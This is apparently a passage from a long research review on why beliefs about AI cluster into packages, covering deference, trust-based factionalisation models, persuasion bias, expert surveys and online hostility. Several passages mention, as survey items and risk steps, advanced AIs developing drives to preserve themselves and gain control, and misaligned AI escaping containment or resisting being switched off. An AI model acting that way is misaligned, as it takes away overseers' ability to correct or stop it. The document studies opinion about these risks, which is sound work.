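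People can also react against someone's opinion. Another reply to Clarke's 2022 post described "anti-deference" in the safety community towards sceptics such as Gary Marcus and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The commenter suggested that when Marcus says deep learning cannot lead to AGI, people who don't take him seriously might respond by expecting AGI even sooner. That would make sense only if Marcus were wrong more often than chance. A sceptic who feels reassured whenever Yudkowsky sounds alarmed makes the same mistake.

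### Published reasons and numerical estimates

Cascades depend on people seeing what others chose but not the evidence behind those choices. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) compares this with a model in which everyone can also see earlier people's evidence. In that model, evidence keeps accumulating and the group eventually settles on the right answer.

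The debate about AI often resembles the second version. Cotra published her assumptions and calculations, and Narayanan and Kapoor published a long case for expecting slow change. Readers can check such work and find errors that they could not find from a conclusion alone, such as Cotra's median date. One critic objected that Cotra's estimate of the computing power used by evolution covered the animals' neurons but not their environment, so an intended upper limit could be far too low.

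Forecasts also carry more information than yes-or-no answers. Suppose one person announces 2040, and a second person, whose own evidence points to 2060, averages the two and announces 2050. Anyone who knows she averaged them can work out that her own evidence pointed to 2060, so that information isn't lost.

Economists have raised the same objection to herd models of investment, because an investor who decides how much to invest reveals more than one who decides only whether to invest. In *On the Robustness of Herds*, Chari and Kehoe (2002) replied that herds return if investors can also choose when to act. People can also choose when to announce a timeline, and many may wait until someone they respect has gone first. Career decisions reveal less than forecasts do, since outsiders see only that someone joined a safety organisation or a frontier company, not how close the decision was.

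Publishing reasons helps only if people check them. Cotra's report is long and technical, and its estimate of 2050 is much easier to remember than the steps that lead to it. Even someone who reads the argument may defer without realising it. A commenter on Clarke's 2022 post noted that a person who hears technical reasons why AI is a certain number of years away may think those reasons convinced her, when she accepted the number because she trusted the speaker.

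### When deference improves accuracy

Most people cannot investigate every question that matters to them. Suppose a software engineer would answer a yes-or-no question about AI correctly 60% of the time, and a specialist 80% of the time. If the engineer can recognise the specialist, she should defer to him, because she would be right more often and could spend the time she saves on work she is good at. Weizsäcker's results suggest that people in her position may give their own opinions too much weight.

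But deferring to the specialist can make the group less accurate even though it makes each engineer more accurate. If 25 such engineers answer independently, their majority is right about 85% of the time. If they all defer, the group is right only 80% of the time. This is another example of Banerjee's herd externality. The majority's advantage shrinks if the engineers have read the same books and make the same mistakes, so deference reduces the group's accuracy less when its members had little independent evidence.

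The engineer must also be able to recognise a specialist. Weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right, so people can learn which ones to trust. Nobody has a record of correctly predicting the arrival of AGI, so someone choosing whom to follow has to rely on weaker signs of expertise, such as success at short-term AI forecasts, experience with current models or the apparent quality of an argument. Cotra's switch to people with more practical experience is reasonable, but those people's forecasts may not be better.

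Someone who thinks cascades have narrowed opinion about AI would need to show that people's independent impressions, collected privately, vary more than their public estimates. Followers should also change their estimates when the person they follow does, even if they haven't heard the reasons. Cotra's change of median from 2050 to 2040 would have been a good test of this if anyone had recorded her followers' estimates before and after.

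A defender of deference would need to show that people's final estimates are more accurate than their independent impressions. Forecasts about AGI can't be checked yet, but researchers could ask for both kinds of estimate on questions that will be answered within a year, such as how well new models will score on a test. The defender would also need to show that people choose whom to defer to based on past accuracy or relevant knowledge.

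Researchers could test how closely people check the reasons they cite by writing a forecast with a serious error and showing it to some readers under a famous name and to others with no name. If fewer readers spot the error when they think Cotra wrote the forecast, then some of the trust they credit to her arguments comes from her reputation. Researchers could run the same test on sceptics using LeCun's name and on accelerationists using Andreessen's.

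## The view that trusting one's own group ties separate beliefs together

Deference can lead a community to agree about when AGI will arrive, but a belief package also links views on logically separate questions. For example, expecting AGI soon doesn't settle whether companies should release open-weight models, which means publishing the numbers a model learned in training so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Someone who expects AGI soon might oppose open release because dangerous abilities would spread before defences were ready, or might equally favour it because otherwise two or three companies would control the technology.

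If nearly everyone who expects AGI soon also opposed open release, something other than the arrival date would have to explain why. One possible explanation is trust. People who agree about one subject listen to each other about the next, so their beliefs on both change together. Converse thought that newcomers learn "what goes with what" from those around them. Three formal models show how such pairings could arise without any good reason for them.

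### Discounting evidence from people who disagree

*Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) simulates people who only want the truth. Each person faces two unrelated problems, and each problem offers a familiar option and a new one, like a doctor's choice between two pills. The familiar option works half the time. The new one works slightly more often, but people don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. They start with random degrees of belief that the new option is better. In each round, they test the option they prefer several times, share the results with everyone and update their beliefs.

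If the members of a group all trust one another's results, the group always ends in agreement. Sometimes it agrees on the wrong option, because once everybody has given up on the new option, nobody tests it again.

Weatherall and O'Connor then let people doubt results from those who disagree with them. Suppose a listener hears someone report evidence E about a hypothesis H. Her new belief is

P(H | E) × t + P(H | not E) × (1 − t)

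where *t* is how likely she thinks it is that the reported result really occurred. She works out *t* from

t = 1 − d × m × (1 − P(E))

and uses zero if the answer is negative. P(E) is how likely she thought the result was before anyone reported it. The distance *d* measures how far apart the two people's beliefs are on both problems together: square the difference on each problem, add the squares and take the square root. The mistrust parameter *m* sets how quickly trust falls with distance. When *d* × *m* equals 1, *t* equals P(E), so the report changes nothing. Beyond that point the listener moves away from the evidence.

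To apply the rule to AI, suppose that Priya is 90% confident that AGI will arrive by 2035 and 50% confident that open release does more good than harm. She hears about a study in which open models helped defenders more than attackers. Beforehand, she thought such a result was 60% likely if open release is beneficial and 20% likely if it is not, which made it 40% likely overall. If she trusted the report completely, her confidence that open release is beneficial would rise to 75%.

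Tom and Lena are both 70% confident that open release is beneficial, but Tom is 80% confident of AGI by 2035 and Lena only 10%. With *m* at 1.5, Priya's confidence rises to 67% if Tom tells her about the study and falls to 44% if Lena does. She reacts differently to the same study only because Lena disagrees with her about timelines.

The drop to 44% depends on a backfire effect that may be rare in real life. Weatherall and O'Connor also ran a version in which people ignore reports they distrust, so Priya would stay at 50%. Separate camps with linked beliefs still formed.

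If Priya thinks Lena has misjudged timelines, she has some reason to doubt Lena's judgement on other questions. Weatherall and O'Connor consider Priya's rule defensible for an individual, and they deliberately left motivated reasoning, social pressure and ideology out of their model.

### What mistrust does to a group

The simulations covered many combinations of group size, quality of evidence and mistrust, with 1,024 runs of each. When *m* is below about 0.71, everyone has some influence on everyone else, and the group eventually agrees, usually on the truth. As *m* rises further, splits on one problem become more common, then splits on both, until a split on both is practically certain.

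To see whether the splits lined up, Weatherall and O'Connor measured the correlation between people's final beliefs on the two problems. They ignored its sign, because the beliefs are equally linked whether one group says yes to both and the other says no to both, or each group says yes to a different one. Whatever the other settings, the correlation was higher in simulations where trust depended on both problems than in those where people judged trust separately for each. Beliefs about three problems also became linked, although the increase in correlation was usually smaller.

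In another version, half the group starts out certain of one answer to the first problem, and the other half is certain of the opposite answer. When they then form beliefs about the second problem, they tend to split along the same line, but which camp adopts which belief is random. If the AI debate worked this way, the people who expect AGI soon could have ended up supporting open release.

In this version, the correlation between beliefs falls once mistrust, *m*, exceeds 1. The reason may be that people with mixed beliefs stop learning from either camp. Suppose one camp is certain that AGI is near and that open release is harmful, and another is certain of the opposite on both. The camps are 1.41 apart. A woman who is certain that AGI is near and that open release is beneficial is exactly 1 from each. If *m* is 0.9, people listen to anyone within 1.11. The camps no longer listen to each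 other, but she can still learn from both and might join either. If *m* is 1.2, the limit is 0.83 and she learns from neither. People like her then form their own camps, and the group can end up with all four combinations of beliefs.

Mistrust also makes the group as a whole less accurate. Only people who favour the better option keep testing it, so those who favour the worse one ignore the people whose results could correct them. As *m* rises, the share of a divided group that holds the false belief approaches half. The only exception was that a little mistrust slightly improved accuracy in some runs, probably because it stopped the group from settling too early. A safety researcher who dismisses whatever accelerationists report about the uses of open models would lose evidence in the same way as an accelerationist who dismisses safety tests.

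This result depends on everyone being honest. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that mistrust can protect a community when some people spread false beliefs on purpose. AI companies and campaign groups have money or influence at stake, so some distrust of their claims is sensible. The harm in the model comes from distrusting people who are trying to find the truth and have reached a different answer.

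### How repetition puts opinions on one line

Beliefs can line up even if nobody distrusts anyone. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, study people who fail to allow for repetition in what they hear, like the newcomer who heard about one report from three people and counted it three times. They found that this mistake, which they call "persuasion bias", causes opinions on many issues to converge to a single "left-right" spectrum, so that a person's place on one issue indicates her place on the others.

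In an example with four people, Iris talks to Jon, Jon also talks to Kim, and Kim also talks to Leo. In each round, everyone adopts the average of their own opinion and those of the people they talk to. They treat what they hear as new each time, although Jon's opinion in the second round already includes what Iris told him in the first. The table gives each person's confidence, in per cent, first that AGI will arrive by 2035 and then that open release is beneficial.

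| | At the start | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 80, 20 | 80, 50 | 65.0, 47.5 |
| Jon | 80, 80 | 60, 40 | 56.7, 48.3 |
| Kim | 20, 20 | 40, 60 | 43.3, 51.7 |
| Leo | 20, 80 | 20, 50 | 35.0, 52.5 |

At the start, each person holds a different combination of views, and the correlation between their answers to the two questions is zero. After three rounds, the correlation is about −0.99. Iris is the most confident that AGI is near and the least keen on open release, and everyone else falls in order between her and Leo.

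Conversation quickly removes differences between people who talk directly. Differences last longest between people at opposite ends of the chain. The same people stay divided on both timelines and open release because each person discusses both questions with the same contacts, even though nobody inferred a view on open release from a view on timelines.

Well-connected people also gain influence regardless of how accurate they are. Jon and Kim each talk to two people, while Iris and Leo each talk to one. Jon's and Kim's starting opinions therefore each count 1.5 times as much as Iris's or Leo's in the group's eventual consensus, even if all four are equally well informed.

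After three rounds, the four opinions on open release are only five points apart, and if the conversation continued, everyone would end up at 50% on both questions. This limits the example as an account of packages of beliefs about AI, because real disagreements about AI have lasted for decades. New models and incidents may restart the argument before people reach agreement, or mistrust may stop them from averaging with the other side.

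### Small differences among like-minded friends

DellaPosta, Shi and Macy (2015) set out to explain why, in four decades of American survey data, political views were correlated with tastes that have no obvious political meaning. Liberals, for example, liked reggae and jazz more than conservatives did and were more likely to read horoscopes. Education, ethnicity, age and other background traits left much of the correlation unexplained.

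DellaPosta and colleagues' explanation combines homophily with influence. People talk mostly to those who resemble them and pick up their opinions, which makes them more alike. In a computer model of these two processes, opinions with no intrinsic connection became widely aligned. When the researchers let a person's background have a tiny effect on their opinions, the process magnified that effect enormously.

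A simplified example shows why both parts matter. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, people who enjoy abstract theory and people who prefer building things, and that 55% of the theorists and 45% of the builders initially oppose open release. In each round, everyone asks five people from their own group and adopts the majority view. After four rounds, about 94% of the theorists and 6% of the builders oppose open release. If people never influenced one another, the figures would stay at 55% and 45%. If they asked people from both groups at random, each group would settle at about 50%. A second question with the same initial difference would split the two groups just as sharply, so people's answers to the two questions would cluster.

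A common cause can explain some of these odd pairings more simply. DellaPosta and colleagues mentioned the comedian Stephen Colbert's joke that liberals hate America and so prefer foreign things such as lattes, but objected that this could not explain a liberal taste for home-grown mysticism. Mutz and Rao (2018), in *The Real Reason Liberals Drink Lattes*, tested a similar idea in a survey of American coffee drinkers. In the survey, 16% of liberals preferred lattes, compared with 9% of conservatives. The number of nearby Starbucks cafés, income and gender all helped to predict who drank lattes, but none weakened the link with liberal views. Controlling for nationalism, however, reduced the coefficient for liberal views from 0.08 to 0.01.

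That calculation used 896 respondents instead of 1,059, so the two coefficients do not describe exactly the same people. It also covers only one of the thousands of correlations that DellaPosta and colleagues found, and nationalism may itself spread among friends. Still, Mutz and Rao show that a pairing can easily look arbitrary until somebody measures the right attitude. In the AI debate, the belief that future systems will be agents could, like nationalism, link several opinions that seem unrelated.

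### Labels and the cost of a mixed position

Labels let people judge how far someone's views are from their own without asking what she thinks. Accelerationists call people who want more caution "doomers" or "decels" (short for decelerationists), and critics of the industry call its enthusiasts "AI bros". A listener who hears that a speaker is a doomer can assume her views on timelines, shutdown, regulation and open release before she speaks.

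Weatherall and O'Connor's model can represent this. In the version that begins with two opposed camps, members of the camps never change their minds about the first problem, so their position on it could equally stand for a social identity such as a political party. Mistrust between people with different identities then splits the group on the second problem, even though neither identity is inherently tied to either answer. Della Lena, Merlino and Zenou (2026), in *Affective Polarization, Media Outlets, and Opinion Dynamics*, go further by assuming that people conform to their own group and actively reject the other group's opinions. They work out when this leads to lasting disagreement, and find that efforts to inform people can backfire.

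Approval and ridicule can also make beliefs look more closely linked than they are. A safety researcher who favours open release can expect her colleagues to approve when she talks about short timelines and to argue when she talks about open weights. She can expect the reverse from open-source developers. It is easiest for her to share with each group only the view it likes.

Suppose 70 of 100 people hold one of two standard packages and 30 hold a mixture, with each side of each question equally popular. The correlation between the two beliefs is 0.4. If 20 of the 30 keep their unpopular belief private, the correlation among the 80 people who state both beliefs is 0.75. Newcomers who learn from public statements will then overestimate how often the two beliefs go together.

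The criticism of Mechanize's founders after they left Epoch shows that people who seem to change sides can face a public backlash. But starting a company to automate the economy is more provocative than holding one unusual opinion. Nobody appears to have measured how often AI researchers lose invitations, jobs or friends for holding a mixed position.

### Hostility in online forums about AI

To measure hostility among the wider public, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected posts from 25 Reddit communities between November 2022 and June 2026. Twenty-one of these communities exist to support, oppose or debate AI, and four cover AI in general. A language model classified about 336,000 posts as toxic or not, where "toxic" means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion. It also identified the target of each toxic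 post.

In the 21 partisan and debating communities, 30.0% of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4% in the general ones. The rate was 35.6% in pro-AI communities and 29.1% in anti-AI communities, but individual communities varied so much that this difference could easily be due to chance.

The targets of toxic posts matter more for the trust view. In pro-AI communities, 67.2% of toxic posts attacked people who oppose AI. In anti-AI communities, 46.5% attacked people who support it, mostly in the three largest. In the general communities, 67.5% attacked AI systems or companies. So in communities that take a side, much of the hostility targets people on the other side rather than the technology.

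Some moderators ban people for belonging to an opposing community, as well as for their opinions. In 2023, the moderators of one anti-AI community announced that they were banning pro-AI users by hand because the bots that normally did so were down. In 2026, a user of a pro-AI community asked why it didn't use a bot to ban members of anti-AI communities. Someone who wanted to read and post in both kinds of community could lose access to one just for belonging to the other, and its members would lose a source of disagreement.

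On posts that people had also labelled, about 73% of those the classifier flagged as toxic were toxic, and it flagged about 79% of all the toxic ones. Zhang and colleagues report that the gap between the two kinds of community remains after correcting for the classifier's errors. They also caution that the communities differ in size, topic and moderation, so the gap doesn't show that taking sides makes people hostile. The gap may arise because hostile people prefer to join a side.

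These forums differ greatly from the communities that argue about catastrophe. Much of their conflict concerns AI-generated art, low-quality content and the use of artists' work as training data. Only one of the anti-AI communities, AIDangers, has a name that suggests a broader interest in risk, and it supplied 1,467 of the 41,447 anti-AI posts. Nearly three-quarters of the users in the whole collection posted only once. AI researchers mostly argue under their own names with people they may need as reviewers, employers or co-authors, which gives them a reason to be polite and more to lose from a lasting grudge. The Reddit figures show that AI can divide people into hostile sides, but they don't measure how much a safety researcher distrusts an accelerationist.

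### Whether trust produced the packages about AI

None of these models was fitted to data on beliefs about AI. Weatherall and O'Connor describe theirs as "how possibly" modelling, which identifies conditions that would be enough to produce a pattern. They accept that a common cause may produce some packages of beliefs. DellaPosta and colleagues likewise say their results do not rule out explanations based on individual traits.

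Some evidence supports the assumption that people carry mistrust from one subject to another. Weatherall and O'Connor cite a 2019 experiment by Marks and colleagues, in which people were less willing to trust someone with a good record on a non-political task if they thought that person held different political views. Whether AI researchers do the same is an open question. To test this, an experimenter could send them a finding about open-weight models, telling half of them that its author expects AGI in three years and the other half that the author expects it in thirty. If this changed how much weight they gave the finding, they would be behaving like Priya.

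Trust can also connect communities if people base it on what they share. Weatherall and O'Connor suggest that people might judge one another by the question on which they agree most, instead of by how far apart their beliefs are overall. Every additional topic would then be another chance to find common ground. AI safety and AI ethics researchers disagree about extinction, but many in both camps want outsiders to be able to inspect AI companies. Under this rule they would listen to each other, whereas under the main model's rule their disagreement about extinction could stop them from learning from each other about inspections.

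The explanations also make different predictions about communities that developed separately. If people hold certain beliefs together only because they trust their own group, chance decides which beliefs are paired, so these communities should often have paired them differently. A shared premise or temperament should instead produce the same pairing repeatedly.

Worry about AI and opposition to open release have not always gone together. When Elon Musk and Sam Altman helped to found OpenAI in December 2015, both were worried about superhuman AI, and they argued that spreading the technology widely would be safer than leaving it to one company. Many worried people now think that publishing the most capable models is dangerous. Worrying about AI therefore does not logically require opposing open release. But models became far more capable after 2015, which gave worried people a new reason to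 want the weights kept private, so some of them may have changed their minds without following anyone.

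## Whether the belief packages are tighter than individual reasoning would produce

Deference and trust in one's own group should make beliefs about AI correlate more strongly than reasoning alone would. Testing this requires an estimate of how strongly the beliefs would correlate if everyone thought for themselves. That estimate is higher for beliefs that logic connects more closely, so a strong correlation can fall below it and a weak one can exceed it.

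### A benchmark for independent reasoning

People often estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by breaking it into steps. Suppose a catastrophe requires very capable AI to arrive, to be misaligned (to have goals its makers did not intend) and to escape people's attempts to contain it. Then

P(catastrophe) = P(arrives) × P(misaligned, if it arrives) × P(not contained, if misaligned)

Multiplying steps of 90%, 50% and 40% gives 18%, while multiplying steps of 90%, 10% and 10% gives 0.9%. Two people with these estimates would differ by a factor of twenty in their overall probabilities, although both put the chance that capable AI will arrive at 90%.

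If people estimate p(doom) by multiplying the probabilities of three steps, their totals should correlate with their answer to each step even if nobody influences anybody, but the steps need not correlate with one another. If the steps vary independently and by equal amounts on a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition, each has a correlation of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with the total and zero with the other steps. Individual reasoning alone could therefore explain why worried people expect AGI more often than unworried people do. It would be more surprising if people who expect AGI soon also thought it unusually hard to contain.

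Even a correlation between two opinions could come from a shared premise. In the earlier example, half the population thinks AI will be an agent, and this belief correlates at 0.6 with both doubting the off switch and wanting a slowdown. Those two opinions then correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 without any social influence. Among people who agree about the premise, the correlation is zero. Excess tightness would be the correlation that remains among people who share the relevant premises.

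The same reasoning gives a benchmark for accelerationists. Whether to speed up AI depends on its benefits and harms, so support for speed should correlate with beliefs about both. But expecting large benefits doesn't logically require expecting small harms, and someone who thinks AI will be extremely powerful has a reason to expect more of both. If accelerationists consistently thought the benefits enormous and the harms negligible, their beliefs would be more tightly linked than logic requires. Their community might still not be the cause, because someone who likes a technology may rate it favourably on every question.

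Comparing people who share a premise has two weaknesses. First, survey questions measure premises imperfectly. Suppose only 70% of the variation in answers about whether AI will be an agent reflects real differences of opinion. Controlling for those answers in the example would then leave a correlation of about 0.14 between views on the off switch and views on the slowdown, even though the premise fully explains the link. Second, the comparison can hide social influence. If a reading group persuaded its members that AI will be an agent, comparing only people who believe this would miss the group's effect.

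### Field's survey of 111 experts

Field's survey is the most direct evidence about how these beliefs relate to each other. Field emailed it to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and about 10% responded. Academics made up 66.3% of the sample and people in industry 16.3%.

The averages for the safety researchers probably include answers from only seven of the ten or so people in that group. Seven is the only group size up to ten that can produce an average of 1.86 (13 divided by 7), and the group's other eight averages are also possible with seven people.

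Field used a language model to extract objections to AI safety from 42 interviews with AI experts, then turned the top nine into statements for people to rate. Field also asked people when humanity should build AGI, defined in the survey as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

Field then drew a network of the most strongly correlated answers, covering five of the nine statements and the question about when to build AGI. A line connects two answers if their correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.25. A correlation of 0.25 is modest, since one answer accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other.

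Two clusters emerged. In the "controllable tool" cluster, people who thought future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that people could always turn them off and that catastrophic risks were overstated. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expected advanced AIs to develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control tended to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Respondents who wanted AGI soon leaned towards agreeing that people can always turn AI off (an average of 3.4 out of 5), while those who never wanted it disagreed (1.8).

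Reasoning alone would produce all of these links if some people started from the premise that AI is a tool and others from the premise that it is an agent. Field did not check whether the links remain among people who share a premise, so the clusters cannot show that the belief packages are tighter than individual reasoning would produce.

The safety researchers explain only part of the clustering. They rated both the off switch and the claim that risks are overstated much lower than everyone else did, which would create some correlation between those answers even if the answers were unrelated within each group. But there were only seven safety researchers, so that correlation would be roughly 0.1. Academics and engineers must also have linked the two beliefs to some extent.

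Some of the other answers don't fit a tight package well. Field reports that views on whether AIs might deserve moral concern barely correlated with the rest. Individual reasoning from the premise that AI is an agent might have produced a stronger correlation. Safety researchers agreed more than academics that AIs might deserve moral concern, but a sample of seven is too small to show much about whether this view belongs to their community's package. Perhaps AI welfare hadn't become a test of which side people were on.

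Industry respondents also rejected the statement that safety work "often slows important progress and wastes time" slightly more strongly than the safety researchers did (1.86 versus 2.14). Engineers who had adopted a complete package of anti-safety beliefs would have been the group most likely to agree with it.

Many respondents seem not to have connected even closely related questions. The claim that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives nearly contradicts the claim that advanced AIs will develop drives of their own. Someone who rejected one claim as firmly as they accepted the other would give ratings that add up to six. The average ratings add up to 6.86 in industry and 6.44 in academia, so at least some people leaned towards accepting both. This could be because they tend to agree with survey statements in general, or because they believe only the most advanced systems will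 develop drives. In either case, these respondents hadn't adopted a consistent set of beliefs from one side.

Some written comments also took mixed positions. One respondent thought the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI, and pointed instead to slow damage from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. Someone with that view could be very worried about AI and still consider it a tool.

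### Familiarity, concern and the reading experiment

Respondents who knew more about AI safety were somewhat more worried. Field asked how well they knew several AI safety terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Familiarity with this term correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. Another term was "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of the respondents who knew that term well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

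Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, individual learning would explain part of the worried package of beliefs. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and sceptics may stop reading early. Joining a safety organisation can also teach someone both the vocabulary and the expected opinion. In the same survey, the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning concepts, so a sceptic could argue in reverse that worry comes from not knowing how the systems work.

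The safety researchers account for some of the 15% figure. An average of 1.29 among seven people means none of them agreed that people can always turn AI off. If all seven knew the term "scalable oversight", leaving them out would raise the figure for people who knew it to a little over 20%. The gap would be smaller but would remain, and it would depend on about 20 people who knew the term.

Field also tested whether a short text would change people's minds. Respondents rated the nine statements, read one of four passages chosen at random, and rated the statements again. One passage, by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, summarised the case for worrying about alignment. Another was Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an older warning about several technologies. The third was a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth,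 from a WIRED article about preventing malicious use of AI, served as a baseline because it mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

Respondents liked Russell's passage best. After reading, they were slightly more concerned on average, but neither this change nor the difference between the passages was statistically significant. Field interprets this as support for the idea that experts hold robust, coherent worldviews.

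The experiment was too small to establish that. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, a comparison between two passages would reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 points or more on the five-point scale. A few minutes of reading might well have a smaller effect, especially on someone who had seen the argument before.

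Field could not test Converse's constraint over time because readers' beliefs did not clearly change. If Russell's passage had convinced readers that AI would have goals, Field could have checked whether they also lost confidence in the off switch, and whether their unrelated opinions changed too.

### How sorting can imitate a tight package

A survey can also find strong correlations because of whom it reaches. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 people, 250 believe both that AGI will arrive soon and that open release is harmful, 250 believe only the first, 250 believe only the second, and 250 believe neither. The correlation between the two beliefs in this population is zero.

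Two camps now form. The safety camp attracts 200 people who hold both beliefs, 25 who hold only the first, and 25 who hold only the second. The rival camp attracts 200 people who hold neither belief, 25 who hold only the first, and 25 who hold only the second. Nobody has changed their mind, but the correlation between the two beliefs among the 500 camp members is 0.6.

Suppose half the mixed members of each camp then adopt their camp's full package. This is influence, and it changes the correlations as follows.

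| Group | After sorting | After influence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 0 | 0.10 |
| Members of both camps | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Safety camp alone | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| People in neither camp | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Sorting changes which people are visible in the debate. It creates a strong correlation among camp members and an equally strong opposite one among everyone else, because most people whose two answers match have joined the camps. Influence changes what people believe, so it creates a correlation in the population as a whole.

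Although views in the safety camp are very uniform, the correlation between the two beliefs there is slightly negative, because nobody rejects both. A member who rejects one must hold the other. Influence barely changes the correlation, because conformity reduces the variation in members' beliefs. A weak correlation within one community is therefore compatible with either sorting or influence.

In this example, 50 people changed their minds because of their camp, but the population's correlation rose only to 0.10. A survey would need nearly 800 randomly chosen respondents to detect a correlation of that size reliably. The real camps are a much smaller share of the population, so their effect would be harder to see. A rise in the population's correlation also would not prove that communities caused it, since a premise spread through the news could have the same effect.

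Field's sample falls somewhere between a population and a set of camps, because it mixed authors from a general conference with safety researchers who mostly came from one fellowship. Also, only 111 of the 1,090 people Field contacted responded. If people with strong, matching views were more likely to answer a survey about AI risk, beliefs could be correlated among the respondents even if they weren't among everyone contacted.

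Changes in a group's forecast over time can also mislead, because they might come entirely from a change in who is forecasting. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) follows individual forecasters for this reason. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, for example, moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Both changed their minds, whereas a safety organisation's average could move by the same amount because it hired five new people.

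### Disagreements inside the camps

If a community gives its members a complete package of beliefs, they should agree on how those beliefs fit together as well as on the main conclusion. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues studied 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalist forecasters with a proven record of accuracy on short-term questions. The researchers chose the groups because they disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. By the end of the study, in May 2023, the median estimate of the probability was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

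The groups' totals were more than 160 times apart, so they had to disagree about at least one step. But they agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would exceed people's cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by then.

The two groups disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and three sceptics said never. Sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that powerful AI might not spread widely. A sceptic who reasons this way judges the first step of the argument separately from the later ones, which the benchmark allows.

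Sceptics were not more optimistic than the concerned group about every harm. They gave a median probability of 4% to people's misuse of AI causing a large drop in human well-being by 2100, compared with 2% in the concerned group. They put the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, which is not far below the concerned group's 40% and too high to reflect a general belief that AI is safe. The questions made these outcomes mutually exclusive, so someone who assigned a high probability to extinction had less left for other harms.

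Members of the same camp also drew opposite conclusions from the same hypothetical event. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what participants would think if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Six of the concerned participants said this would make an existential catastrophe less likely, and five said more likely. Among the sceptics, two said less likely, five said more likely and four saw no effect. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign of dangerous systems to come.

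Yet the camps were sharply divided on whether this growth would happen. The concerned group's estimates of its probability ranged from 15% to 75%, and the sceptics' from 0.1% to 11.2%. People who had copied a package might agree that rapid growth is coming without agreeing about what it would mean. But people who reasoned independently from different expectations about AI could produce the same pattern, and the question of what the growth would mean may have been too unfamiliar for either camp to have a standard answer.

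On some other questions, the concerned group agreed more than the sceptics did about how an event would affect the risk. For instance, everyone in the concerned group would have been less worried if researchers found a convincing theoretical solution to alignment, while many sceptics said it would make no difference. The concerned group's unanimity needs no social explanation, because almost anyone would reason that a solution lowers the risk. The sceptics' estimates had little room to fall.

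The study is better at finding loose connections between beliefs than at measuring tight ones. Its groups came from opposite ends of the debate, and Open Philanthropy staff and the wider effective altruism community recommended many of the concerned participants. Within a group of 11, researchers could distinguish a correlation between two beliefs from chance only if it were at least about 0.6.

### Beliefs that do not divide the groups

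The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that experts and superforecasters gave almost the same dates for AGI. The Institute surveyed its panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters between 20 April and 11 May 2026. If worry about AI came with a fixed set of forecasts, the less worried group should have expected AGI later.

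For this question, AGI meant a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Both experts and superforecasters gave a median probability of 80% that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The superforecasters also expected AI to master eight-hour software tasks in 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

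In an earlier tournament, held in 2022, superforecasters were far less worried than experts. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for the median AI expert. Superforecasters also expected slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that they gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI went on to achieve on four tests, while experts gave 24.6%.

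So in 2022 the superforecasters were less worried than the experts and expected slower progress, but in 2026 they expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did. If superforecasters are still less worried, then expecting fast progress is less closely tied to expecting danger than the belief packages suggest. The evidence is inconclusive because the two projects used different panels and the Institute did not report new extinction estimates alongside the 2026 dates. The groups also don't match the camps in the public debate, since the 2026 experts included economists and industry leaders as well as people who study AI risk. And even when two groups have similar medians, individuals' views on speed and danger can be strongly correlated.

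The 2022 tournament also suggests a common cause unrelated to AI. Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to every potential cause of extinction, including nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, although the gap was widest for AI. In the 2023 study, sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. General outlooks like these could connect many beliefs about AI, as could belonging to a community that worries about several catastrophes.

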